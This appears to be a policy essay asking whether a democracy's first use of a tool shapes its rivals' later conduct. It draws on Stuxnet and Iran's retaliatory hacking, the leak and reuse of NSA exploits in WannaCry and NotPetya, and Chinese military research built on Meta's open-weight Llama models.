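# Does First Use by Democracies Shape What Adversaries Later Do with AI?

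## What would it mean for one state's first use to change another's?

Governments that adopt a new weapon, surveillance method or way of influencing opinion have to guess how other states will respond. Policy makers usually rely on one of two claims: "if we use it, others will follow", or "if we don't, they will anyway". A democracy that holds back can keep a dangerous tool out of its enemies' hands, at least for a time, if the first claim is right, but only gives up an advantage if the second is. Cyber attacks, armed drones, mass surveillance and covert online influence campaigns have existed long enough to compare these claims with what states later did. AI that persuades people or picks targets in war has a much shorter record.

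In his April 2012 speech *The Efficacy and Ethics of U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*, John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said the United States was the first nation to regularly carry out strikes with remotely piloted aircraft in an armed conflict. He also said that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow".

"They will anyway" is the more common claim in discussions of AI. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, argued in 2023 that other countries would press ahead with military AI whatever democracies chose. Chatham House's *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment* (2023) objected that Karp had invoked Robert Oppenheimer without mentioning his fear of starting a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Karp still held his view in March 2026, when he supported giving the US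 Defense Department wide freedom in using AI products. Fortune (2026) quoted the condition behind it: "If we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". A month later, Fortune (2026) reported on a Palantir manifesto warning that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons. President Trump made the same argument in September 2026, the day after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins".

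A government can consistently believe that its rivals will get a tool regardless and that its own behaviour affects what they do with it. Brennan held a version of both beliefs about drones. He told the same audience that other nations already had drones and that more would get them, but he thought American conduct could influence the standard those nations kept to: "We cannot expect of others what we will not do ourselves."

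### First use, restraint, rivals and democracies

First use means the earliest known operational use of a tool by a state, whether against people or systems abroad or on its own population. Testing or owning a tool does not count. It is only the earliest known use because another state may have used the tool earlier in secret. Restraint means a state's decision not to use, sell or develop a tool when it could, whether or not it announces the decision. A state that has no cyber weapon because it lacks the engineers to build one is not showing restraint. A rival is a state that the first user treats as an adversary and whose later conduct needs explaining.

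"Democracy" is harder to define. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts states into four classes using scores from country experts. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and adequate freedom of speech and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections without enough of those freedoms, and a closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. The United States, Britain and Israel were all electoral democracies in 2025. The United States dropped out of the liberal class that year, for the first time in over half a century, and Israel did so in 2023. All three count as democracies here.

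India, Ukraine and Türkiye are the arguable cases. V-Dem classes all three as electoral autocracies, along with Russia, so by its measure the war in Ukraine is not between a democracy and an autocracy. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the report, call the cut-offs between classes arbitrary because the underlying scores run continuously from 0 to 1. Pew Research Center lists two other organizations that rate democracies, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit, and each asks somewhat different questions. An argument about democracies is therefore weak if it depends on how Ukraine or Türkiye is classified.

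### Five channels, and the alternative

One state's first use could change a rival's conduct in five ways. The examples use two invented countries, a democracy called Aland and its rival, Boria.

- Demonstration: first use shows others that a tool works and how to use it. Aland wrecks the controls of a Borian dam with malicious code, and planners in several countries who had thought this impossible ask for money to do the same.
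- Retaliation: the target builds or uses a tool because it was the one attacked. Boria sets up a hacking unit in the month after the dam fails and sends it against Aland's banks.
- Tool capture: the first user's own code, hardware or model ends up in other hands. Borian engineers recover the code from the dam's computers, change the target and release it again.
- Precedent: first use gives others a legal or moral argument for doing likewise. Boria blacks out a neighbour's capital, and its foreign minister repeats the justification Aland gave for the dam.
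- Supply: sales, or a refusal to sell, decide who obtains a tool and from whom. Aland refuses to sell armed drones to a third country, which buys them from Boria instead.

The alternative to all five explanations is parallel development, in which the rival was building the tool anyway, for its own reasons. Boria's laboratory began writing such code three years before anyone interfered with the dam, intending to use it on a neighbour, and finished on schedule.

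The channels reach different states. Only the victim can retaliate, and only those who obtain the code can reuse it, but every government learns of a successful attack and can use it as an excuse for its own. Supply requires no first use, so it is the only channel through which restraint can directly backfire, by sending a customer to a less scrupulous seller. Several channels may also operate at once, as when an attacked state retaliates with the attacker's own code and cites the attacker's legal arguments.

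That Boria acted after Aland is consistent with every one of these stories. The history of the submarine, as *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, tells it, is a useful warning. In the First World War German submarines sank unarmed merchant ships, in breach of international law. Britain afterwards tried to have submarine warfare banned outright and failed. Britain and the United States then backed rules, agreed in 1936, that obliged a submarine to see to the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. In the Second World War both Germany and the United States ignored them. Told as a sequence, Germany went first and America learned from it. But the United States was by then fighting Japan, an island empire that lived by its shipping, with submarines it had built for its own navy, and it had reason enough to sink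 merchantmen without a German example. The dates cannot decide between the two accounts. (Here, too, the democracy came second.)

There is a more general reason not to infer influence from the order in which states first use a tool. The same article points out that the kinds of drones and hacking tools that have surprised large states are not especially advanced, and that most are sold commercially in some form. When anyone can get the parts, several states will develop the same tool within a few years of each other, and one will be first even if it had no influence on the others.

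### Four tests

Four questions do better than the calendar.

If the rival already had a prototype, a trained unit or a budget line before the first use, that is evidence of parallel development. The evidence is strongest when the earlier work closely resembles what the rival later did. A small hacking unit that defaced websites does not prove that the same state would have gone on to attack power stations.

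Another test is whether the responding state's internal documents give the same reasons as its public justifications. Any government accused of wrongdoing has a reason to say the other side started it, so a speech blaming Aland is weak evidence that Aland was the cause. A planning paper that nobody expected outsiders to read is much better evidence, though officials asking for money exaggerate foreign threats in private too. Such papers seldom come out of Beijing, Moscow or Tehran, so often only the public justification is available and we have to rely on the other three tests.

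One test is whether states not exposed to the first use behaved differently. If Boria built a cyber force after the attack and similar countries that nobody had attacked built theirs at the same time, the attack probably explains little. Which states count as exposed depends on the channel. The comparison is fairly straightforward for retaliation, since most states were not the victim. It may be impossible for demonstration, since newspaper coverage of the attack may leave no state unexposed.

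One state's first use could change the timing or manner of a rival's use. If a programme progressed slowly for years and then tripled its budget within months of an attack, the acceleration needs explaining. So does a sudden switch to the first user's technique or choice of targets.

### Whether, when and how

Acceleration is how much sooner a rival uses a tool because another state used it first. It equals $T_0 - T_1$, where $T_1$ is the date the rival first used the tool and $T_0$ is the date it would have done so if the other state had never gone first. If the two states developed the tool in parallel and the first use did not affect the rival's timing, acceleration is zero. If the rival would otherwise never have used the tool, $T_0$ is not finite. People who say "others will follow" often seem to have this case in mind without saying so.

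Nobody can observe $T_0$, but the tests can narrow it down. Suppose Boria had a working prototype in 2012 and used the tool in 2014, and that comparable states with no exposure took three to five years to get from prototype to use. Boria would then have been ready between 2015 and 2017, and the first use brought it forward by one to three years. The estimate is crude, and it is only as good as the comparison states. It does at least turn a quarrel between "they copied us" and "they would have done it anyway" into a question of how much, to which the answer can easily lie in between. (How much acceleration a head start is worth takes a formula, which comes near the end.)

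Manner needs separate treatment because the first user can strongly influence it even when acceleration is zero. Boria might have flown armed drones in the same year whatever Aland did, yet still have taken from Aland the practice of killing suspects in countries where it was not at war. Brennan worried about this kind of influence. A rival can also copy the tool but use it on different people, such as its own citizens, in which case the first user has affected the timing but not the manner.

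### Norms and the cascade

Precedent is the channel that depends most on what states think is acceptable. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) gives the standard account of how such views spread. It defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and describes up to three stages in a norm's development. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt the norm. If enough do, a "norm cascade" begins, in which other states follow because of pressure to conform, a wish for international legitimacy and their leaders' desire for self-esteem. In the last stage, states take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Many norms never get past the first stage.

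Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that the cascade rarely starts before about one third of all states have adopted the norm. Their two main examples fit this figure well. Twenty states, around a third of those then existing, gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty states, again around a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and by their count 124 had joined the treaty that December.

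Most people now think the norms in both examples are good, but the mechanism doesn't require a norm to be good. Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms of racial superiority and imperialism were once powerful because enough people believed in them. The norm that a state may kill its enemies abroad by drone could in principle spread in the same way, with a democracy among its early promoters.

The theory does not fit rivals well, for two reasons. A norm applies to actors "with a given identity", and a government that defines itself against the Western democracies has little reason to want their approval. Counting how many states have adopted a norm also makes more sense for voting rights than for a weapon that perhaps ten states can build. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this with the idea of critical states, without which a norm fails in its purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines,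 for example, was not critical to banning them. Yet the landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to sign. Margarita Petrova, who studied that treaty and the later one on cluster munitions, argues that norms of this kind can take off because great powers oppose them. Her finding is evidence against the idea that the leading democracy's choice determines what other states come to think is right. It offers less hope for restraining rivals, since Russia and China also opposed both treaties.

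Norms help researchers in one way by leading governments to explain themselves. American officials felt obliged to say why they still needed landmines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as proof that the officials recognised the emerging norm, but distinguish the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour. Similarly, when a rival quotes an American legal argument, the quotation shows that the precedent was available and worth citing, but not whether the rival would have acted without it.

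### Is there anything special about democracies?

The best candidate is openness. Courts, newspapers, legislatures and leakers make a democracy's conduct visible, and its officials have to defend it in words that others can quote. Brennan's speech is an example. Jane Harman, a former congresswoman, said when introducing him that while in office she had "danced around" the drone strikes because the government had never officially acknowledged them. Brennan said he was acknowledging them because the president wanted more openness with the American people. The next day Human Rights Watch (2012) quoted his sentence about precedents in an attack on the policy, complaining that he treated limits on killing as matters of discretion rather than law. By 2015 the transcript was Exhibit 18 in a federal lawsuit.

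If openness matters, it should matter most for demonstration and precedent, because they influence only those who know what happened. It should matter little for tool capture, because malicious code left on a victim's computer can be reused just as easily when a dictatorship wrote it. Openness could also help restraint, since rivals can more easily believe in a ban that a legislature has passed and courts enforce than in a promise from a closed government.

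Another possible explanation is that other states respond to American military strength rather than to American democracy. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* describes the American way of war as reliant on technological superiority. The United States would therefore often be first even if it were not a democracy, and other armies would study it because it is strong. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how states responded when a closed government was the first to use a tool of similar importance.

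Democracies' openness also distorts the evidence. A democracy's secret programme is more likely to reach the press than an autocracy's, and to reach it sooner, so the list of earliest known uses probably overrepresents democracies.

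## Did the cyber attacks on Iran create Iran's cyber attacks?

The claim that others will follow fits Iran better than almost any other country. About two years after the world learned that malicious code had wrecked Iranian centrifuges, Iranian hackers were wiping computers in Saudi Arabia and blocking the websites of American banks. INSS (2024), an Israeli security institute, concluded that Iran first built up its cyber capabilities largely in response to the attack on the centrifuges. The evidence supports part of that conclusion.

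### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, thin cylinders that turn at very high speed and break easily. Stuxnet attacked them by taking over the industrial computers that run the plant. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner showed that the code contained two attacks. The overpressure attack closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained them. The rotor speed attack changed the frequency of the electricity driving the motors, so that the rotors ran too fast and later far too slowly. The code hid both attacks from the operators. In *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Schneier put the overpressure attack at about ten times the complexity of the rotor speed attack and thought it strange that the attackers had used it first. They turned to the cruder rotor speed attack years later, and outsiders discovered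 it fairly soon.

The number of broken centrifuges is an estimate, because the model Iran used often broke on its own. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that the losses exceeded normal wear and that Stuxnet could explain them. David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who investigated the operation, put the number at 984, a fifth of the plant's machines. Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018) estimate in *Iran's Cyber Threat* that the sabotage set Iran back by more than a year. By contrast, an academic paper described in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* argued that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses Iran's engineers would otherwise have missed, and that output rose the following year.

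Stuxnet came to light in June 2010. Two years later Sanger, citing participants, reported that the United States and Israel had built it in an operation called Olympic Games, which began under George W. Bush and continued under Obama. Fidler (2012), in *Stuxnet decoded*, wrote that the report confirmed what many people had suspected, and most later writers accept Sanger's account.

The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* recalls Sanger's account of Obama's fear that any American acknowledgement of cyberattacks would help other countries, terrorists or hackers to justify their own. Iran later cited Stuxnet when Washington accused Iranians of attacking American banks. A deputy foreign minister replied that a government that had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities was "not in a position to level accusations". This is only a weak form of precedent, because he used Stuxnet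 to discredit Washington. His government went on denying the attacks, so he never claimed a right to do the same.

### The attacks of 2012

In April 2012 destructive code overwrote hard drives at Iran's oil ministry and the National Iranian Oil Company. Anderson and Sadjadpour write that Israel reportedly ran the operation alone. That August a program called Shamoon deleted data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company, and left them unable to restart. The hackers got in by compromising a handful of IT staff, and the damage eventually reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

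The bank attacks were simpler. A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic from many machines until customers cannot reach it. A few young Iranians broke into thousands of poorly protected websites and used the sites' combined bandwidth to attack American banks this way. They posed as the Palestinian al-Qassam Brigades, according to The Cipher Brief's *Tehran's Path into Cyber Warfare*.

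Sources disagree about when the floods began. The US National Security Agency (NSA) put the start in August 2012, and Anderson and Sadjadpour put it in September. But in 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians with attacking 46 companies from late 2011 to mid-2013, as Stewart (2020) told a committee of the House of Representatives. If the prosecutors were right, the floods started before anyone wiped the oil ministry's computers, and at about the time the US Treasury imposed new sanctions on Iran's oil and financial sectors, in November 2011.

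### What the NSA knew

The most useful document on Iran's motives comes from the files that Edward Snowden, a former NSA worker, leaked. *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* is a two-page set of NSA talking points, dated 12 April 2013, for a meeting with GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. It covers the attacks on the banks and on Aramco in separate paragraphs and treats them differently.

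The NSA wrote that intercepted communications indicated that the attacks on the banks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector", and that senior Iranian officials were aware of them. Intercepts are the closest available evidence to the private planning papers that would settle the question, and the agency had no obvious reason to invent a finding that puts some of the blame on its own side. But "Western activities" could include sabotage, sanctions or both, and the word Stuxnet does not appear in the memo. The officials may have known about the attacks without ordering them. The memo also does not quote the intercepts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the NSA overheard an instruction or a later explanation.

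The NSA memo called the wiping of Aramco's computers the first destructive attack the agency had seen from Iran. It added that Iran, as the victim of a similar attack on its own oil industry in April 2012, had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". It did not call the Aramco attack retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Competition Between the United States and Iran* summarises the memo as if it had, and others have called the attack, known as Shamoon, revenge for Stuxnet. They may be right about Iran's motive, but the memo is not evidence for it. The NSA thought Iran had learned from the April attack, and that paragraph of the memo does not mention Natanz. The agency also did not say whether Iran had copied code or only an idea, or whether it would have wiped anyone's computers without the example.

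### Revenge or imitation?

The argument that Iran learned by demonstration is strongest for data wiping. Someone erased the computers of an oil company in Iran, and four months later Iranians erased the computers of an oil company across the Gulf. Iran's hackers were capable of wiping data, but Stuxnet's technique was far beyond them. Anderson and Sadjadpour found no publicly documented Iranian attack that needed tools beyond the skill of Iran's own hackers, who worked in teams of ten at most. Iran's attacks therefore provide little evidence about the effects of captured code, unlike attacks that used the tools later stolen from the NSA. According to Stewart, Iranian hackers were still targeting employees of firms that make and operate industrial control systems in November 2019. Stuxnet had hijacked this kind of equipment a decade earlier.

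So Iran probably learned little from Stuxnet about how to carry out cyber attacks, but the government did learn how exposed it was. INSS describes "a severe national shock", and a frightened government may pay for hackers without having learned how to build a Stuxnet.

Retaliation explains both Iran's choice of American banks as targets and a later lull in its attacks. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that disruptive attacks on the United States subsided after the 2015 nuclear agreement, while espionage continued. If Iran had simply acquired a new skill and wanted to use it, the agreement should have made less difference.

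But Iran often hacked in retaliation for things other than cyber attacks. Iranian hackers broke into the Las Vegas Sands casino company in 2014 after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, had advocated using military force against Iran. INSS lists Iranian cyber operations in response to the American killing of the Revolutionary Guard commander Qassem Suleimani in 2020. The sanctions of November 2011 are therefore a plausible cause of the bank attacks. If the United States had imposed the sanctions but left Natanz alone, Iran might well have attacked American banks anyway.

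### What Iran was doing before it found Stuxnet

Iranian hacking predates the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010, which supports the case that Iran's cyber attacks developed in parallel with the attacks on Iran. The Iranian hacking forum Ashiyane opened in 2002, and Anderson and Sadjadpour date the first tools and campaigns of state-aligned hackers to 2007. They trace these first operations to the government's fear that foreign powers would use the internet to overthrow it.

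That fear grew in June 2009, when Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's disputed re-election brought an estimated two million people onto the streets of Tehran. Pro-government hackers used malware to spy on the protesters and flooded opposition websites with traffic. In December 2009, a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army defaced Twitter and took it offline for several hours. Anderson and Sadjadpour call the protests a pivotal moment in Iran's embrace of offensive hacking. They also found that the hackers did not clearly separate enemies at home from enemies abroad, and that malware used to spy on the protest movement later turned up in destructive attacks on Saudi institutions.

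By 2010, then, Iran already had hackers who worked for the state, its own reason to employ them, and practice in the technique it would use on the banks. It also had foreign examples of that technique. In 2007, during Estonia's quarrel with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, floods of traffic blocked Estonian government and bank websites. In Russia's war with Georgia the following year, hackers disabled or hijacked Georgian government systems while the armies fought. In July 2009, attackers flooded South Korean government and bank websites, and South Korea blamed the North. The floods against American banks look much more like these attacks than like Stuxnet, which took years to prepare and broke machines.

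A commentary in The Christian Science Monitor takes the argument further and denies that Stuxnet "set off an arms race". It argues that arms races reflect rivalries rather than cause them, and that weaker states had been looking for ways around American military power since the defeat of Iraq's army in 1991. This convincingly explains why a government like Iran's would want cyber weapons, but it explains less well why Iran moved from defacing websites to destroying data in under three years.

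### Money and organisation

If Stuxnet made the difference, Iran's cyber spending should have jumped after 2010. The best available figures, collected in Craig and Valeriano's *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (2016), show Iran's published cyber security budget rising nearly sixfold, from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015, much faster than its spending on information technology as a whole. But the figures begin three years after Stuxnet came to light, so they cannot show whether spending jumped in response. The attacks on Aramco and the banks had already happened before 2013, so either they cost very little, the money came from some other budget, or both.

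The larger numbers deserve less trust. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran embarks on $1b. cyber-warfare program* appeared in December 2011, and members of Congress heard the same figure at a hearing the next April. US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, had a budget of $447 million in 2014. It is hard to believe that Iran was spending more than that and getting so much less for it, and Anderson and Sadjadpour put its commitments to cyber security at tens of millions. The Revolutionary Guards' claimed cyber army of 120,000 includes university teachers, students and clerics. Iranian budgets also use the label "cyber" broadly. The Record's *Iran updates budget to allocate $71.4 million to 'cyberspace' operations* found that $63 million of it went to the state broadcaster's "cyberspace activists", whose work is propaganda.

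The organisational evidence is better. In March 2012 Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to defend Iran's networks and find new ways to attack those of its enemies. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Iran's Emergence as a Cyber Power* calls Stuxnet the "forcing function" that led Iran to formalise and expand its capability. The council came 21 months after the discovery of Stuxnet and a month before the wiping attack on the oil ministry, so the wiping attack cannot have been the cause. But the council's members included media chiefs and it worked on a separate national internet, which fits a government worried about protesters as well as one worried about sabotage.

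A Washington Institute study calls Stuxnet the "second shock" to Tehran, which seems about right. INSS similarly writes that Iran "rapidly accelerated" capabilities that were "only nascent", so Iran already had some capability to build on.

### Do cyber attacks usually provoke cyber attacks?

We cannot learn how often this happens from one country's history. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found that 20 of 126 active pairs of rivals had engaged in cyber conflict. According to ISACA's *State-on-state Cyberconflicts*, they counted 111 incidents, grouped into 45 disputes. The United States and Iran account for seven of the incidents in that period, six American and one Iranian, the defacement of Twitter.

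In a later paper for the Cato Institute (2019), Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examine how states responded to 272 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, about a third, the target responded by cyber means within a year, and 54 of those responses were mild, such as defacing a website. Of the other 35, 25 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. They conclude that "attacks do not beget attacks".

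The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the researchers allowed a year for a reply, Iran's would not count as one. Stuxnet came to light in June 2010, the bank floods began at the earliest in late 2011, and Aramco belonged to a country that had attacked nobody. A third is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same rivals attack each other in years when nobody has provoked them. And as Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (2013) pointed out about the earlier work, a dataset built from press reports probably misses a good deal of what governments do. (Valeriano is also a co-author of the study of arms races, which concluded that Stuxnet had sparked Iran's build-up, while conceding that it could not demonstrate cause. The two findings are compatible, since a state can build a force because of an attack and still not answer that attack within the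 year.)

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) used much finer data, covering 1,841 mostly low-level cyber attacks by the two sides in Ukraine from August 2013 to February 2016, and 26,289 violent events on the ground. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each side's daily hacking and violence from what both sides had done on previous days. The fighting was clearly reciprocal. After thirty days, unexpected changes in government violence explained 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, and changes in rebel violence explained 7 per cent of the variation in government violence. They found no discernible reciprocity between the hackers. That result held when they changed the period, the types of attack and the order of the variables, and data from Syria's civil war also showed that hacking was independent of the fighting.

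Yet in one of their interviews, Eugene Dokukin, who led the most active group of pro-Ukrainian hackers, said he had founded it in March 2014 in response to Russian cyber attacks. A daily model cannot detect that kind of retaliation, because it happens once and its effect lasts for years. Iran's reaction, if it was one, was the same kind. The studies are good evidence against the fear that each cyber attack sets off a chain of quick replies, but they provide little evidence on whether a spectacular attack persuades its victim to build a force.

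### Up to the 2026 war

Iran kept using its 2012 methods for years. A new version of Shamoon hit Saudi institutions between November 2016 and January 2017, and another damaged hundreds of servers at the Italian oil company Saipem in 2018. Anderson and Sadjadpour saw no significant change in sophistication over a decade of Iranian operations. However, INSS reports that experts agree Iran has progressed considerably since Stuxnet but disagree about how far. By 2024 Iran and Israel were reportedly trading cyber attacks continually.

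The Stuxnet explanation for Iran's cyber attacks came back when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. Sampson, in *Bombs, Drones, and Malware*, a newsletter on the war, describes Stuxnet as the moment when the two countries "handed Iran the blueprint". The claim that Iran learned its techniques from Stuxnet is doubtful, for the reasons already given. Iran's hacking during the war is also poor evidence about Stuxnet's influence, because any country being bombed has reason enough to attack its enemy's computers.

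### How much sooner?

The cyber attacks on Iran probably did almost nothing to speed up Iran's own use of traffic floods and defacements. Iran was already doing both in 2009, and the sanctions gave it a motive to use them against American banks. A generous estimate of the speedup would be a year.

Destroying data abroad is different, because the NSA had seen nothing of the kind from Iran before August 2012. North Korea is a rough comparison because it was also isolated and under sanctions, but no one is known to have sabotaged it as the United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran. North Korea took 44 months to go from flooding websites with traffic in July 2009 to shutting down South Korean banks and broadcasters with malware in March 2013. Iran took 32 months to go from defacing Twitter in December 2009 to wiping Aramco's computers in August 2012. At North Korea's pace, Iran would have carried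 out such an attack in August 2013. By this comparison, the attacks on Iran brought its first destructive attack abroad forward by about a year.

North Korea is only one comparison, and an imperfect one, because it could also have learned from Shamoon. The cyber attacks on Iran could have brought Shamoon forward by only a few months if sanctions alone would have provoked a similar attack. However, the attack on Adelson's casino suggests that by 2014 Iran was willing to do serious damage without any cyber attack to avenge. That implies an acceleration of about two years, or perhaps three if Iran's hackers needed the practice they got at Aramco. A range of a few months to three years seems fair, with one year as the best single guess. The influence of the earlier attacks is clearer in the form of the Aramco attack than in its timing, since Iran very likely took the idea of wiping an oil company's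 computers from whoever had just done it to Iran.

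## What happens when a democracy's own tools reach its rivals?

Iran's hackers seem to have taken an idea from the attacks on their country, but none of Stuxnet's code. Hackers working for North Korea, Russia and China took American code and used it. Tool capture differs from the other channels because the rival only has to get a copy of the tool. It doesn't have to learn a lesson, want revenge or look for an excuse. The first user never intends this and may not find out for years.

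Most of the captured tools were exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw in other software to break into a computer or take control of it. An exploit works until the software's maker issues a correction, called a patch, and the computer's owner installs it. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day and has no patch. An intelligence agency that discovers a zero-day in Windows can report it to Microsoft or keep it secret and use it, and the NSA kept several secret.

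### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction the hacking tools of the Equation Group, the name security companies use for what they believe is an NSA unit. Nobody has shown publicly who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, describes what followed. In January 2017 the group published a list of its files. On 14 March Microsoft patched many of the flaws the tools exploited. On 14 April the group publicly released a large cache of the tools, including EternalBlue, which lets an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network without its user clicking on anything.

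Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, on the damage to the National Health Service (NHS). A security researcher triggered a kill switch in the code that evening. In December Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea and put the cost in the billions of dollars, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Itkin and Cohen put it in the hundreds of millions.

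WannaCry could spread only to machines whose owners had not installed Microsoft's March patch, or that ran versions of Windows too old to receive it. The British government had told NHS bodies in 2014 to plan to stop using one such version, Windows XP. The National Audit Office found that the NHS's technology agency sent critical alerts to patch in March and April 2017. At a White House briefing, Bossert said that the pattern of damage reflected "the quality of the defenses" rather than the attacker's intent, and that Russia and China had suffered badly.

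NotPetya followed in June 2017, and its makers also used leaked NSA tools, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and put the damage in the billions of dollars. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

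The leak did not make either government start destructive cyberattacks any sooner. North Korea had attacked South Korean banks and broadcasters four years earlier, and Russian hackers had cut the power to part of western Ukraine in December 2015. But within about two months of becoming public, the leak had given both states a way to spread damage across the world, on a scale neither had shown before.

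It's less clear that the NSA's *use* of the tools contributed to the leak. If the Shadow Brokers stole them from the agency's stores, the theft could have happened even if the NSA had never used them, and only a decision not to build or keep them would have helped. If an NSA operator left them on a server during an operation, then using them led to the leak. Two Chinese cases offer better evidence about the effect of use.

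### Chinese groups that had the tools before the leak

Buckeye is a hacking group that researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. On 31 March 2016 it broke into a target in Hong Kong using a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that leaves a hidden way into a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers leaked DoublePulsar more than a year later.

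Symantec's *Buckeye*, the 2019 report that disclosed this, gives reasons to think the group had only a few of the NSA's tools. Its version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that leaked and seemed to be newer. The group never used the program the NSA used to control its tools. Symantec's researchers thought the group might have built its own version of DoublePulsar from recorded network traffic, perhaps after watching an NSA attack. They considered a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider less likely. CERT-EU, the European Union's computer security team, called the source unknown.

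If Symantec's researchers guessed right, the NSA gave a rival the tool by using it. An exploit has to reach its target intact to work, so anyone who records the traffic on the target's network has a copy to study.

The Jian case is older, and the evidence of copying is stronger. Jian is an exploit that gives an attacker who is already inside a Windows computer full control of it. Microsoft had attributed it to APT31, another Chinese group. Itkin and Cohen compared it with an NSA exploit from 2013 and found that the two arranged their data in memory identically. Both contained the same arbitrary values, including a two-character string that means nothing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Jian also had instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw Jian exploits. The NSA's programmers, unlike APT31, had a reason to include them, because they shared that part of the code with a different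 exploit that did work on Windows 2000.

Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 obtained the NSA's actual files around 2014. They suggest that the group captured the files during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, during an NSA operation on a third-party network that the Chinese were also watching, or by breaking into the NSA's infrastructure. Of these, only a break-in could have happened without the NSA using the exploit against someone. The American company Lockheed Martin later detected Jian, APT31's version of the exploit, and reported it to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 had used it against an American target.

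### What could these groups do without the NSA?

Buckeye was already a capable group, and the captured tool saved it some work. It had been spying since at least 2009, and Symantec says it used zero-days of its own in 2010 and 2014. To deliver DoublePulsar, it combined a flaw that the NSA also exploited with one that Buckeye seems to have found itself, which Microsoft did not patch until March 2019.

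APT31 looks weaker, because its programmers left in a message naming the wrong type of flaw and altered some values only halfway, as if afraid of breaking code they didn't fully understand. But Chinese hackers used the same wrapping around another Windows exploit from 2018, which Itkin and Cohen did not trace to the NSA, so APT31 probably had other suppliers. The NSA's code gave APT31 an extra way to take over Windows machines from late 2014 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. American tools probably helped both groups spy somewhat better, but neither started spying sooner because of them.

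### Open weights: Llama in Chinese military laboratories

A rival often doesn't need to steal an AI model, because some companies publish theirs. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. When a company releases a model with open weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, other people can run it on their own machines, train it further and remove its safeguards. Other companies keep the weights secret and only let customers send questions and receive answers.

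In 2024, six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, described a system called ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the team further trained an early Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna, another offshoot of Llama, on tests of military questions. But both were small models, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, so this is not a known case of first use.

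Cheung found other military work on Llama. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft manufacturer, had a Llama model choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, and the scores of their jamming strategies rose by 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers in the eastern city of Yueqing were studying how such models might help police sort reports and decide where to send officers.

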